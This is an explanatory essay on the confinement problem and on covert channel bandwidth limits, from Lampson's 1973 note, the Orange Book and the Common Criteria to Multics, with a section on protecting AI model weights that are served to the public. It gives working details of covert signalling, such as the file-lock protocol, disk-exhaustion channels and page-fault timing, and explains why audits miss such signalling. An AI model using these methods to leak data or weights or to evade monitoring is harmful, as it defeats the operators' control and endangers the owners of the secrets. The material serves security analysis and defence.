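# The confinement problem and covert channel bandwidth limits, from time-sharing systems to AI model weights

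## Lampson's 1973 note on confining a program

The confinement problem is how to run a program on private data without letting the program pass that data to anyone except its caller. It arose on time-sharing systems, where many people used one computer at once and often ran programs written by strangers. Butler Lampson of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center named the problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), a three-page paper in *Communications of the ACM*. Most later work on the problem concerns covert channels, which are paths by which a program can send information in violation of the system's security policy. The problem has since come up again for cloud servers shared by several customers and for machines that hold model weights, the numbers produced by training that make up an AI model.

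### The customer and the service

Lampson considers two programs, a customer and a service. The customer has private data and needs the service, a borrowed program, to process it. For example, a firm might rent out a tax program that has to read a client's accounts to calculate the tax, and the firm might want the accounts for itself. By 1973 designers knew fairly well how to stop a service from reading files that the customer had not opened to it, but this access control does not protect data that the customer gives the service on purpose.

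A service can harm its customer by doing the job badly or by leaking the customer's data. The customer can use wrong answers as evidence to support a claim, but a leak generally leaves no sign. Lampson saw no general technical way to prevent bad work except certifying the program, though he had some hope of technical safeguards against leaks. A confinement method had to work on any program, including one written to escape. It did not have to keep every program working, and one that tried to escape might get stuck.

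### Seven leaks

Lampson numbers the possible leaks from 0 to 6, roughly from the most obvious to the most obscure. A service with its own memory can keep the data and return them when its owner calls it (leak 0). It can write the data into a permanent file in the owner's directory (leak 1). It can also create a temporary file and give the owner access (leak 2), though the owner must check often enough to read the file before the job ends and the file disappears. A system can hardly forbid temporary files, since so much ordinary computing needs them. The service can also use the system's message facility to send the data to a program its owner is running (leak 3).

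Leak 4 is the bill, because the service's owner must get a copy and the service can choose an amount that encodes a message. If a bill can be any whole number of cents from $0.00 to $10.23, it has 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible values and can carry ten bits. Lampson thought that suitably restricting the form of the bill would reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits" and that eliminating it would take much stronger measures. In a variant, the owner pays for the computer time the service uses, so the amount of time carries the message. Having the customer pay for the time removes this variant.

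Leak 5 works through file locks and leak 6 through the load on the machine. In leak 6, the service varies its mix of computing and disk traffic, or how often it makes the system move pages of memory to and from disk. Another program, running at the same time, observes the effect on the machine's performance. Other people's jobs disturb the signal, but Lampson pointed out that as long as the service has any effect on performance, a suitable code will get the message through reliably, though the rate may be very low.

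### One bit through a file lock

Lampson credits both of these leaks to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories, but his note works out only the file lock in full. Some systems refuse to let one program write to a file while another has it open for reading, since the reader might otherwise get a half-changed version. A service can use this rule to signal its owner if it is allowed to read files that the owner is allowed to write. While the service holds one of these files open, the owner's program cannot open it for writing, so an open file can stand for 1 and a closed file for 0. The owner's program reads the value by trying to open the file for writing, and closes it at once if the attempt succeeds.

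One file for the data is not enough, because the two programs run at unpredictable speeds on a shared machine. The receiver has to know when a new bit is ready, and the sender has to know when the receiver has taken it. Lampson uses two more files for this, *sendclock* and *receiveclock*. To send a 1, starting with all three files closed, the programs go through these steps:

| Step | What happens | *data* | *sendclock* | *receiveclock* |
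|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The sender opens *data*, then *sendclock* | open | open | closed |
| 2 | The receiver detects that *sendclock* is open, tests *data*, records a 1 and opens *receiveclock* | open | open | open |
| 3 | The sender detects that *receiveclock* is open and closes *sendclock* | open | closed | open |
| 4 | The receiver detects that *sendclock* is closed and closes *receiveclock* | open | closed | closed |
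| 5 | The sender detects that *receiveclock* is closed and can set *data* for the next bit | next bit | closed | closed |

To send a 0, the sender leaves *data* closed in step 1, and the other steps stay the same. The service opens and closes files it is allowed to read and never writes to any file, so a check of its permissions would find nothing wrong.

### Storage, legitimate and covert channels

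Lampson sorts the leaks into three classes. Storage channels use anything kept by the supervisor (now called the operating system) that the service can write and an unconfined program can read, immediately or later. Legitimate channels are permitted outputs, such as the bill, in which the service can encode extra information. Covert channels, in Lampson's use, are paths not intended for information transfer, such as the service's effect on the system load. The file lock is therefore a storage channel, and only leak 6 is covert.

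Later writers widened the meaning of "covert". *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), a manual published by the US government's National Computer Security Center, lists the successive definitions. The 1977 definition by Schaefer and colleagues covers storage into variables that describe the state of a resource, which includes the file lock. Kemmerer in 1983 counted any channel that uses things "not normally viewed as data objects". Under the US security criteria, a channel is covert if it lets a process transfer information in a way that violates the system's security policy, and this is the sense in general use today. Millen notes in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* that people now call storage and timing channels covert, and treat Lampson's legitimate channels as cases of "information hiding".

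Because the term is defined by policy, the same path can be a covert channel on one machine and harmless on another. A multilevel system holds data of several classifications, such as High and Low, for users with different clearances. The usual policy lets information flow up from Low to High and forbids the reverse, so a path upward is no violation. On a machine whose policy keeps High and Low wholly apart, that path is a covert channel. The guide holds that the notion has no use where users may share their own files as they please. A Trojan horse, meaning a program that does something useful and secretly serves someone else, can release a user's files there through ordinary requests, so covert channels start to matter once the system has closed such open channels.

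The wider class has two main kinds. In a storage channel, one program changes a stored value or state and another reads it, while in a timing channel, one program affects how long something takes and another measures it. Gligor keeps the distinction for consistency with the criteria but grants that the two kinds are not fundamentally different. In the file lock example, the same leak would count as a timing channel under the guide if the two programs synchronized by watching a clock instead of using *sendclock* and *receiveclock*.

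A side channel differs from both in having no willing sender. *Time Protection* (2018), a paper on operating systems, distinguishes a covert channel in the narrow sense, which has two colluding parties, from a side channel, in which a victim gives information away through its normal operation. The standard example is Paul Kocher's 1996 attack on encryption software, which Hook (2007) shows in a few lines of code in *Confinement*, a set of lecture slides. The software does one extra multiplication for every 1 in the binary form of the secret key, so its running time depends on how many 1s the key has. Information can leak fastest when the parties collude, because the sender can choose the signal that the receiver reads most easily. A defence that holds against a willing sender should therefore hold against an unwitting one on the same channel, but the reverse does not follow.

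### Noise and capacity

A channel is noiseless if the receiver gets every symbol exactly as sent, and noisy if other activity on the machine sometimes corrupts one. A channel's capacity is the highest rate, in bits per second, at which it can reliably carry information. The US criteria call this the maximum bandwidth, which Gligor admits is an abuse of a term from analog radio and telephone work.

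Lampson's remark about leak 6, that noise slows a channel down without closing it, follows from the standard formula for channel capacity. Suppose each use of a channel carries one binary digit, and noise flips that digit with probability *p*. The capacity per use is then 1 − H(*p*), where H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). With no noise, each use carries a full bit. If noise flips 40% of the digits, the capacity falls to about 0.03 bits per use. Two programs that can use the channel 100 times a second can still send about three bits a second, though the sender has to spread each bit over many uses. Capacity reaches zero only at *p* = ½, where the digit received is independent of the digit sent. A defender who relies on a busy machine to drown the signal needs that level of noise, which ordinary workloads have no particular reason to produce.

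### The rules of confinement

Lampson first requires that a confined program keep nothing from one call to the next. This prevents leak 0, and most systems of the time could enforce it easily. With that requirement met, one rule, which Lampson calls total isolation, is enough to guarantee confinement: "A confined program shall make no calls on any other program."

Lampson also calls this rule "quite impractical". A call here means any transfer of control that the program causes, including calls on the supervisor. The rule has to forbid supervisor calls because, as the file lock shows, even innocent-looking ones can leak information. The system load example shows that a program can leak information without explicitly calling the supervisor, because the supervisor also runs whenever it moves a page of memory or gives another program a turn on the processor. Crowell, Ng and colleagues point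 out in their 2013 survey, *The Confinement Problem*, that a totally isolated program produces no results and uses no processor, storage or network.

The next rule, transitivity, loosens this by letting a confined program call another program if that program is also confined or the customer trusts it. The supervisor cannot be confined, so the customer has to trust it not to leak the data or help a confined program leak them. The supervisor is part of what security engineers now call the trusted computing base, the hardware and software on which a system's security depends.

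A trustworthy supervisor must guard against every possible leak, so its designers have to list all the channels and then block each one. Lampson doubted that there was "any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity, and offered the listed examples as all the possibilities that had come to mind. Recognizing that a file lock is a kind of storage is the hard part, but Lampson thought blocking storage channels was fairly straightforward. The supervisor can remove the file-lock channel by making a copy whenever someone tries to write a file that a confined program is reading. The confined program continues with the copy, and the writer learns nothing.

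Lampson proposes masking for legitimate and covert channels, which means that the caller determines everything the confined program puts into them. The customer therefore writes the service's bill, as in industrial purchasing, where the vendor publishes its prices and the buyer works out the sum and sends a purchase order, which the vendor may refuse. The service can likewise reject the call. Because the customer computes the bill from published prices, the service cannot use it to send a message.

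A covert channel needs a further rule, enforcement, because specifying a system load does not produce it. The supervisor has to make the program's visible behavior match what the customer specified. Lampson suggests slowing the program down or generating spurious disk references, "or whatever", and calls the matter conceptually straightforward. If a customer specified that the job takes ten minutes and reads the disk fifty times a second whatever the data are, the supervisor would have to pad every job to that pattern. A job that needed only two minutes would take ten, and nobody else could use the other eight, because a change in what other users get is the signal the rule is meant to suppress.

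At the end of the note's body, Lampson concedes that enforcement may take a great deal of resources, and that a customer "willing to accept some amount of leakage" could use fewer by bounding the capacity of the covert channels instead. This one-sentence suggestion perhaps had the largest practical effect of anything in the note. It changed the question from whether a program can leak to how fast it can leak, which the US criteria of the 1980s went on to answer in bits per second. Lampson gave no figure and no method for arriving at one.

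Over a channel of capacity *C*, a program can leak at most *C* × *T* bits in a time *T*, so the protection a bound gives depends on how large the secret is and how long the program runs. Millen gives the example of a 512-bit encryption key, which even a channel of one bit per second can leak in under nine minutes. A bound also covers only the channels that somebody has found, so a designer who settles for a bound must still make the list that Lampson doubted anyone could complete.

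### Lipner on storage and time

In *A Comment on the Confinement Problem* (1975), Steven Lipner of the MITRE Corporation, a research organization that worked for the US military, compared the problem with the rules that military systems already used for classified data. He found that both aimed to stop information from flowing where it should not, and that the military rules did much to close the storage channels. The main rule, the *-property (read "star property"), bars a program that can read High data from writing anything that Low users can read, so a borrowed program cannot store secrets where those users could get them. Finding every object to which the rule should apply is laborious, but Lipner thought it possible.

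Lipner had offered an alternative to the *-property, the "high water mark" rule, which gives each new file the classification of the most secret thing its creator has read. In *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem*, an informal MIT memo that predates Lipner's conference talk by a few weeks, Saltzer (1975) pointed out that this rule opens a channel. If Low programs can detect new files, whatever their classification, a confined program can send a ten-bit message by creating between 0 and 1,023 files. Saltzer thought the *-property avoided this problem, since it appears to rule out detectable creation, and suggested renaming it the "confinement property". An experienced designer looking for storage channels had proposed a rule that contained one, which supports Lampson's doubts about complete lists.

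Time was much harder to deal with, because access rules work on objects and a system can't label time as one. Shmatikov summarizes Lipner's reasons in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*. Every program can tell the time roughly, from a clock or by counting the instructions it has executed. It can also affect timing, by waiting or by running a set number of instructions and then stopping. One program can therefore use timing to send information to another, and removing either ability from programs in general would cripple most of them.

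Lipner's remedy was to give each program a virtual time that depends only on its own activity. Suppose a High program ties up the disk and a Low program has to wait an extra fiftieth of a second for its data. The Low program can measure that delay on an ordinary clock. A virtual clock does not advance for delays that other programs cause, so the disk read appears to take the same time as always and the Low program cannot detect the delay. However, a user at the terminal can still time the output with a wristwatch, which the system does not control, so Lipner was unsure whether the scheme could work at all.

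Lipner wrote that storage and legitimate channels could be closed with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert channel "seems to impose a direct and unreasonable performance penalty" (quoted by Hook). According to Purdue University's lecture notes, *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*, Lipner also suspected that closing it might be impossible where programs share physical resources. Crowell and colleagues likewise attribute the difficulty to shared resources, which almost every system has. They explain that a function can take constant time only if no other program's demands can slow it down.

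Forty years later, the estimate could be checked against a working system. *Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland* (Wu and Ford, 2015) describes a hypervisor, software that runs several virtual machines on one physical computer. Deterland gives each virtual machine an artificial clock driven by the number of instructions it has executed. To address the wristwatch problem, it holds all output until the end of a fixed interval, so an outside observer learns little from exactly when an answer appears. In some configurations, the overhead was under 10% for heavy computation and for work that can tolerate delay, but it was higher for interactive work. So "unreasonable" was too strong for some kinds of job and about right for others. Deterland limits the rate of the leak to outside observers but does not eliminate it, which is the same concession Lampson made. Other designers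 kept real time and made the clocks deliberately inaccurate.

### A very large secret and a stream of answers

A company that offers an AI model to the public must let the program that computes answers read the weights, often around a terabyte for a frontier model, and send those answers to people who must not get the weights. Total isolation would leave the company with no product. Masking fails too, because a caller who could determine the output in advance would not need the model. Lampson's remaining option is to bound the capacity, which is easier to do usefully when the secret is large. A terabyte is eight trillion bits and would take about 250,000 years to leak at one bit per second, compared with minutes for Millen's key. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues that a cap on leaked bits limits the harm when the harm is spread over many bits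 of the secret, but may do almost nothing when only a few bits matter. A thief who wants a working copy of the model needs a great many bits, so a cap can help. But the answers leave far faster than one bit per second, through a legitimate channel that the company cannot close. The company therefore needs to determine how far it can reduce the total rate at which information about the weights gets out, through both the answers and unintended paths, while the model still does its work.

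## The Orange Book's bandwidth limits and the rules that followed

Lampson left open how much leakage a customer should accept. Ten years later, in August 1983, the US Department of Defense's Computer Security Center offered figures in bits per second in the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, usually called the Orange Book after the color of its cover. In December 1985 the Department of Defense (1985) reissued the criteria, with a few changes, as a standard that its agencies had to follow when evaluating the security of systems for classified data. Marvin Schaefer, who had worked on the 1977 definition of a covert channel, was one of the original architects of the criteria, and Steven Lipner, by then at the Digital Equipment Corporation, was among the reviewers.

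The Center wanted secure computers to be widely available commercially, so it tested manufacturers' products and gave each one a rating. The rating did not depend on where a customer would use the product, so evaluators had to judge a leak without knowing which secrets the machine would hold. A separate official, the designated approving authority, decided whether the product was good enough for each installation.

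### Requirements for classes B2, B3 and A1

The ratings run from division D, for products that do not qualify for a higher one, up to division A. In division C, users decide who else may read their files. In division B, the system also enforces classification labels, which users cannot override. Division B has three classes, and the requirements on covert channels begin with the second, B2.

Labels are not enough, as an experience that Millen recounts shows. Millen had just proved mathematically that an experimental operating system kernel at MITRE obeyed the Bell–LaPadula model, a formal version of the military access rules. At a project meeting, the kernel's designer, Lee Schiller, then explained that a High program could signal to a Low one by using up the disk quota, which the Low program could detect. The proof covered access to labeled objects like files, but free disk space is not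 a labeled object. The criteria therefore require a separate search for paths like this, which becomes more demanding from class to class.

| Class | Channels the developer must search for | Audit | Method of analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| B2 | Storage channels | The system can record events that might be the use of a known storage channel | Informal methods are enough |
| B3 | Storage and timing channels | As B2, plus an alarm when suspicious events build up | Informal methods are enough |
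| A1 | Storage and timing channels | As B3 | Formal methods, with a justification for every channel that remains |

In all three classes, the developer must measure the maximum bandwidth of each channel it finds or make an engineering estimate of it. The developer must also document the channels and the trade-offs of restricting them, and test whether its methods of slowing them work. If the use of a storage channel is not detectable from the audit log, the developer must include that channel's bandwidth in the documentation. *DoD Standard 5200.28*, a list of the 1985 changes, reprints the B2 rule on auditing storage channels without marking it as new, so the rule apparently dates from 1983.

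The Orange Book treated timing channels more lightly than storage channels. At B3, developers had to look for timing channels. In its 1993 guide, the National Computer Security Center interpreted this as identifying every part of the machine that could serve as an independent source of timing, such as a processor. But even at A1, the audit requirement covered only storage channels, so a developer who had found a timing channel and estimated its rate did not have to give administrators a way to see anyone use it.

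An A1 system has the same security functions as a B3 system, but the developer has to provide stronger evidence that they work. The developer writes a mathematical specification of the trusted computing base and uses formal methods to search it for covert channels, although informal methods are acceptable for timing channels. According to the 1993 guide, a developer who analyzes only the specification, not the source code, may miss some channels. The drafters expected systems beyond A1 to address timing channels more fully, and described most of the improvements they envisioned for such systems as beyond the technology of the time.

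### Three figures and their reasons

The Orange Book gives its bandwidth figures in section 8, a one-page text called *A Guideline on Covert Channels*. It begins by noting that a slow channel is less dangerous than a fast one, but that many techniques for slowing a channel also slow the system for its legitimate users. Developers therefore needed a rough idea of how much bandwidth was too much.

The Orange Book considered a covert channel's bandwidth "high" if it exceeded 100 bits per second, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It deemed it inappropriate to call a system secure if it could leak information as fast as a common device normally produced output. 100 bits per second is roughly ten characters of text a second, or a typed page about every three minutes.

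Under the Orange Book, a channel with a maximum bandwidth below 1 bit per second was acceptable "in most application environments", because every multilevel system has a number of slow channels deeply ingrained in its design, and reducing them further could be very expensive.

The third figure, one bit in ten seconds, concerns auditing. The Orange Book accepts that some systems could not remove every channel of 1 bit per second or more and still perform acceptably. Such systems could record the use of these channels with little loss of performance, and administrators could use the records to detect a serious leak and act on it. The Orange Book therefore recommends that the trusted computing base be able to audit any channel that might exceed 0.1 bits per second. It gives no reason for choosing one bit in ten seconds over one bit in two seconds or in a hundred.

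The guideline gives little advice on channels between 1 and 100 bits per second, which are neither "high" nor clearly acceptable, except that the system should be able to audit them. A more serious weakness is that none of its reasons for the limits depends on the secret being protected. It bases the top figure on the speed of office equipment and the middle one on the cost of repairs. This suited an evaluation that ignored how a product would eventually be used, but it left open whether a given limit would protect anything.

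### Guidelines or requirements

The Orange Book presents these figures as guidance, although later papers sometimes describe them as rules that a system had to satisfy. Part I states the requirements for each class in sentences with "shall". Part II contains the rationale and guidelines, and the introduction describes section 8 as "guidance to system developers on expectations in dealing with the covert channel problem". Section 8 also uses softer wording, such as "it is felt that" for the 1-bit figure and "wherever possible" for auditing.

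The class requirements refer readers to section 8 but set no rate above which a product fails. As worded, they allow a B2 system to contain a storage channel of several thousand bits per second if the developer has found it, estimated its rate and met the audit and documentation rules. At A1, the developer must also justify keeping it.

In 1999, Millen first wrote that the National Computer Security Center had evaluation requirements on channel rates, then corrected this: "Actually, there were never any requirements, just guidelines". Millen added that these were constantly expanding and changing. The Center warned readers of its 1993 guide that it might not contain the current bandwidth policy and that they should ask the Center for it. Evaluators apparently worked with a policy that could differ from the published text, so a manufacturer that wanted a rating had good reason to take the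 figures seriously, even though they were not binding as written.

### Satellite images and session keys

In the National Computer Security Center's guide, Gligor restated section 8 as a policy with a lower and an upper limit. Developers could ignore channels below the lower limit of 0.1 bits per second. They should eliminate faster channels where possible, slow the rest to the upper limit of 1 bit per second where possible, and provide for auditing any that stayed above the lower limit. Gligor conceded that the two limits "are not justified based on any specific policy". The right limits depend on what a system is for, which nobody knows when designing or evaluating a product. The guide gives two examples.

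In the first example, a system processes 10,000 classified satellite images, such as pictures of crops in certain countries. Each image has 512 × 512 points of 8 bits each, or about 2.1 million bits. The system has a covert channel of 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the rate the Orange Book calls high. One image takes about 200 seconds to leak, so at most 18 images can leak in an hour, less than 0.2% of the collection. A spy who wanted much more would have to use the channel for so long that auditors would very probably notice. Gligor judged the threat negligible and set the lower limit for this system at 10,000 bits per second "or even higher".

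The second example involves a much smaller secret, a 64-bit encryption key that lasts for a login session of about eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second, too slow to require auditing under the Orange Book, leaks the key in just under 11 minutes. The key is exposed for most of the session, and auditors have little chance of noticing in time. Gligor proposed an upper limit of 0.002 bits per second, at which a whole key takes more than eight hours to leak.

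The same arithmetic works for any secret. The times below assume a channel that runs without interruption at its full rate.

| Secret | Size in bits | At 0.1 bit/s | At 1 bit/s | At 100 bits/s | At 10,000 bits/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session key | 64 | 11 minutes | 1 minute | Under 1 second | Under 1 second |
| One satellite image | 2.1 million | 8 months | 24 days | 6 hours | 3.5 minutes |
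| 10,000 satellite images | 21 billion | 6,600 years | 660 years | 6.6 years | 24 days |
| One terabyte of model weights | 8 trillion | 2.5 million years | 250,000 years | 2,500 years | 25 years |

A tolerable rate therefore depends on the size of the secret and how long it stays valuable. If a thief needs *S* bits while the secret is still valuable, a period of length *L*, the rate has to stay below *S*/*L*. For the session key, the limit is 64 bits divided by 28,800 seconds, or about 0.002 bits per second. For a terabyte of weights that stay valuable for two years, the limit is about 127,000 bits per second, more than a thousand times the Orange Book's threshold for a "high" rate.

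This calculation is only as accurate as its estimate of how much data the thief needs, and both of Gligor's examples overestimate that amount. At 0.002 bits per second, half of the key leaks in about four and a half hours. The remaining 32 bits have about four billion possible values, which a computer can try in turn, so the thief can have the key well before the session ends. A thief who has recorded the encrypted traffic can also use the key after it expires. The satellite example treats all images as equally valuable, but a Trojan horse that can recognize the 18 most important ones will send those first. The example also relies on auditors to catch a long leak, although Gligor's own policy does not require auditing for a channel below the lower limit. For model weights, *S* may likewise be smaller than the full terabyte if a less exact copy is enough for the thief.

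The Orange Book's figures also apply to each channel separately. Twenty channels that each carry 0.9 bits per second are all acceptable, but if programs can use them all at once, the system leaks 18 bits per second in total. The National Computer Security Center advised developers to consider such combinations, but acknowledged that the criteria neither required nor recommended doing so.

Gligor also considers who could receive the data and how easily. A channel of 1,000 to 10,000 bits per second may be acceptable on a B2 system that processes only Secret and Top Secret information and cannot leak anything below Secret, because every possible recipient already has a high clearance. The same channel may be unacceptable on an A1 system that also serves people with low clearances or none. A channel that depends on how the processor divides its time among programs may reach 5 to 300 bits per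 second in theory, but it is hard to use on a busy machine because other programs disturb it and the sender cannot control the schedule. The guide ignores channels that only administrators can use, because administrators have more effective ways to disclose secrets.

Because all this varies between installations, the guide leaves the limits to the officials who approve each system for use. It recommends that manufacturers build in delays that an administrator can adjust. Millen had seen a simple version, a setting that added a chosen number of milliseconds to every system call. A high enough setting can make the channels as slow as desired, but it also slows everything else that uses system calls.

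### Auditing a channel

The Orange Book relied on auditing to deter people from using covert channels that a system could not practically close. The National Computer Security Center explained that this works only if auditors can detect every use of a channel from the log and identify the sender and receiver, without false alarms about ordinary work. But the criteria require only that a system be able to audit storage channels, not that anyone turn the auditing on.

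Even with auditing on, covert use is hard to recognize because it consists of ordinary requests to the operating system. In Lampson's file lock example, the log would show only permitted openings and closings of files, mixed in with everyone else's. The audit records of the time typically listed the program, the file or other object, their security levels, the type of request and whether it succeeded. They did not record the shared variable that carried the information, such as the amount of free disk space or the state of a lock. If a request fails because a resource has run out, the error may point to a particular channel, but after a successful request the auditor often cannot tell whether the program was sending, receiving or doing its normal job.

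Shieh and Gligor (1990), in *Auditing the use of covert storage channels in secure systems*, concluded that an audit system that meets only the Orange Book's minimum requirements would miss many uses of covert storage channels. Such a system would need major changes in design and implementation to detect them all. Some timing channels are even harder to audit because they use shared hardware, such as the memory bus, where logging is impractical.

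An auditor who notices suspicious activity can estimate from the log how fast data was leaving, but generally cannot tell what the data was, since the sender can encrypt it first. The auditor cannot even distinguish a message from random noise. The sender named in the log may also be innocent, because a Trojan horse runs under the name of the user who started it. That user has no reason to be deterred, and the spy who wrote the program may be someone else.

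Auditing also takes time. A weekly review of the logs would reveal a leak of the whole satellite collection long before it was complete, but it would come too late to protect a session key. Auditing therefore protects large secrets better than small ones, and model weights are very large. But this helps an operator only if someone reads the logs and can recognize a leak in them, and the Orange Book's minimum did not ensure either.

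### Millen's objections and the question of real attacks

By 1999 the figures looked dated. Millen wrote that the terminals behind the 100-bit figure were ASR-33 teletypes, of which few remained. Researchers had also found hardware channels, such as competition for the memory bus, that carried thousands of bits per second and were nearly unavoidable. If almost every machine has such a channel, a guideline that classes 100 bits per second as high either disqualifies almost every machine or has no effect.

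Millen also objected that even 1 bit per second was too fast for an encryption key. Together, his two objections leave the Orange Book's scale with little use, because hardware had made its top figure unattainable and its middle figure was unsafe for small secrets such as keys. Proctor and Neumann had already gone further in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* (1992), arguing that designers of multilevel systems should stop taking covert channels for granted.

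Millen wrote that everyone who hears about covert channels asks whether they are a real threat. An attacker has to plant a Trojan horse that finds the sensitive data, encodes it and sends it out over a long period. A second program has to run at the same time at a lower security level to receive the data, and neither program can set off an alarm. Researchers had demonstrated such attacks in laboratories, but for many years nobody would say publicly whether an enemy had tried one, because the subject was sensitive. At a workshop not long before Millen's paper, Bob Morris, a former chief scientist of the National Computer Security Center, said that one had.

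Morris was in a good position to know, but Millen reports no date, system or amount of data, and the question was only whether anyone had tried. The answer is evidence that at least one attacker found the method worth the trouble. It doesn't show how often such attacks happen or whether they work, so an operator deciding how much to spend on covert channels today can't use it to estimate the probability of an attack.

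### Covert channels in the Common Criteria

The Orange Book gave way to the Common Criteria, an international standard under which laboratories evaluate security products for many governments. The standard separates what a product does from how thoroughly the evaluators examine it. It defines seven levels of thoroughness, called evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7.

Version 2.1 of the Common Criteria (1999) required covert channel analysis from EAL5 upward. At EAL5 the developer analyzed the channels and the evaluators checked the analysis. At EAL6 and EAL7 the analysis had to be systematic. EAL6 was for products that protect "high value assets against significant risks", a description that would fit a store of model weights. EAL7 was for extremely high risks, and in practice it suited only products with a narrow security function simple enough for extensive formal analysis. EAL4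 did not require covert channel analysis, so a product could get a respectable rating without anyone having looked for channels.

The next major revision, version 3.1 of the Common Criteria (2006), aimed to remove redundant evaluation work and activities that "contribute little to the final assurance of a product", according to its foreword. It no longer has a separate family of requirements for covert channel analysis. Evaluators instead consider covert channels, if they are relevant to the product, as part of a single general vulnerability analysis.

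Covert channels do still appear by name on the other side of the standard, in its catalog of security functions. The current edition of the Common Criteria (2022) has four components for "illicit information flows (i.e. covert channels)":

| Component | What the product must do about covert channels |
|---|---|
| FDP_IFF.3 | Limit them, without necessarily eliminating any |
| FDP_IFF.4 | Eliminate some of them |
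| FDP_IFF.5 | Eliminate all of them |
| FDP_IFF.6 | Monitor them against specified maximum capacities |

None of the four components contains a figure in bits per second. Where a capacity is needed, the standard has a blank, and whoever writes the security requirements for a product or product type fills it in. The same people decide whether to include any of the components, so a firewall or smart card can pass an evaluation without them.

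Like the Orange Book, the standard also covers auditing. If a product's requirements include both generating audit records and a component that tolerates some leakage (FDP_IFF.3, .4 or .6), the use of known covert channels should be auditable at the "basic" level of detail. The standard does not require anyone to read these records, either.

The move to this edition is nearly complete. According to *CC 2022 Transition* (2024), a summary by the testing laboratory atsec, most new evaluations under version 3.1 had to start by 30 June 2024. Evaluations that follow a published set of requirements exactly can still start under version 3.1 until the end of 2026. Until the end of 2027, laboratories may also use requirements written for version 3.1 in evaluations under the 2022 edition. The Common Criteria body has since issued corrections to the 2022 edition, with no sign of a return to fixed limits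 (Common Criteria, 2025).

### Control SC-31

US agencies also have a catalog of safeguards for their own systems, *Special Publication 800-53* from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which addresses covert channels in control SC-31. CSF Tools' *SC-31* reproduces the current text, which requires an organization that adopts the control to analyze which aspects of communication within its system could serve as covert storage or timing channels and to estimate their maximum bandwidth. This is close to what B2 and B3 required of developers, and NIST still regards developers as best placed to find the channels.

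Open Security Architecture's *SC-31 Covert Channel Analysis* lists three optional additions. The first is to test some of the channels to see which are exploitable, and the second is to reduce their maximum bandwidth to "organization-defined values". The third is to measure the bandwidth in the system's operational environment rather than where developers built it, a distinction that also appears in an older version of the text on STIG Viewer. The third addition addresses part of Gligor's complaint, since a channel's rate depends on the machine and the other work running on it. The second addresses the rest by letting each organization choose its own limit.

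No class of system has to apply SC-31 by default. NIST publishes starting sets of controls, called baselines, for systems where a breach would have a low, moderate or high impact. CSF Tools lists SC-31 in none of them, nor in the privacy baseline or the three baselines for industrial control systems. It applies only if an organization adds it or another rule or contract requires it. NIST recommends covert channel analysis where information could flow between security domains without authorization. Its examples are multilevel systems, systems that connect security domains, and systems that hold export-controlled information and connect to outside networks.

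A data center that keeps model weights and answers requests from the public has much in common with the last of these, whether or not export controls cover the weights. An operator that adopted SC-31 in full would still have to set its own limit. To do so, it would need to estimate how many bits a thief needs and how long the weights stay valuable, and to measure every channel it could find.

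## Finding and measuring channels in Multics and Secure Xenix

In the 1980s, manufacturers who wanted a rating of B2 or higher had to find and measure the covert channels in whole operating systems. The work on two of those systems is well documented. Multics was a large time-sharing system that MIT, Bell Laboratories and General Electric began developing in 1965 and Honeywell later sold. Secure Xenix was IBM's hardened version of Xenix, a Unix system for personal computers.

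### Filling a disk pack

The National Computer Security Center began its formal evaluation of Multics in December 1982 and awarded it a B2 rating in September 1985, according to Van Vleck's *B2 Security Evaluation*, a history by people who worked on the system. Honeywell had to supply the covert channel analysis. *Covert Channel Analysis* (Loepere, 1984), a bulletin to the other Multics developers, describes the method. Several people who knew the system's internals met to go through its mechanisms. Each person proposed ways to signal with a mechanism, and the others bluntly criticized the ideas before they went onto a list. The developers then checked whether each channel existed, how hard it was to use and how fast it could run.

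Loepere's classic storage channel uses a disk pack shared by programs at several levels. To send a 1, a High program takes the last free record on the pack. To send a 0, it leaves that record free. A Low program then requests a record, and the request fails if the pack is full. Any fixed-size resource that programs share, such as a table of running processes, can carry a signal this way. These resource-exhaustion channels were by far the most common type.

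The remedy is to give each program its own share of the disk pack, with the shares adding up to no more than the whole. A program that fills its share then takes no space from the others. A quota helps only if High and Low programs do not share it. In Lee Schiller's example at MITRE, the disk quota was itself the channel, evidently because programs at both levels drew on it.

Honeywell's list had 47 candidates. Of these, 37 were storage channels, 4 were timing channels and 6 turned out not to be channels at all. The National Computer Security Center's *Final Evaluation Report Honeywell Multics MR11.0* (1986) gives the estimated rates of the storage channels and what Honeywell did about them:

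| Estimated rate | Channels | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Over 100 bits/s | 10 | Closed, or slowed by adding noise |
| 10 to 100 bits/s | 8 | Audited or slowed |
| 1 to 10 bits/s | 5 | Audited or documented |
| Under 1 bit/s | 11 | Ignored |
| "Privileged" | 2 | Documented |
| "Generic" | 1 | Closed |

Security had been a goal of Multics from the start, but the system still had ten storage channels in the range that the Orange Book calls high. Loepere told colleagues that B2 required them to remove or slow any channel in that range, so Honeywell evidently treated the guideline as a rule. The rates were engineering estimates in a proprietary document, and outsiders could not check them. The evaluators noted that reliable estimates were difficult to make, and gave this as one reason Honeywell seldom slowed channels one by one.

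### Signals in the paging rate

Like other systems of its kind, Multics kept most data on disk and brought a page into main memory when a program needed it. A program that asks for a missing page causes a page fault and has to wait for the page. In Loepere's classic timing channel, a High program causes either many page faults or none, and a Low program times its own page faults. Every other program on the machine causes page faults too, so the channel is very noisy. Loepere expected it to be usable at a low rate when the machine was otherwise quiet and the two programs used an elaborate code.

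An earlier demonstration had gone better. In about 1976, Bob Mullen of Honeywell showed two processes to a colleague who thought timing channels were too slow and noisy to matter. Whatever someone typed into one process came out of the other a few seconds later, at about the speed of a teletype. The processes communicated only through page faults, on a large Multics system at MIT under an average load. The code was primitive, and the receiver occasionally lost its place and printed an X instead of a letter.

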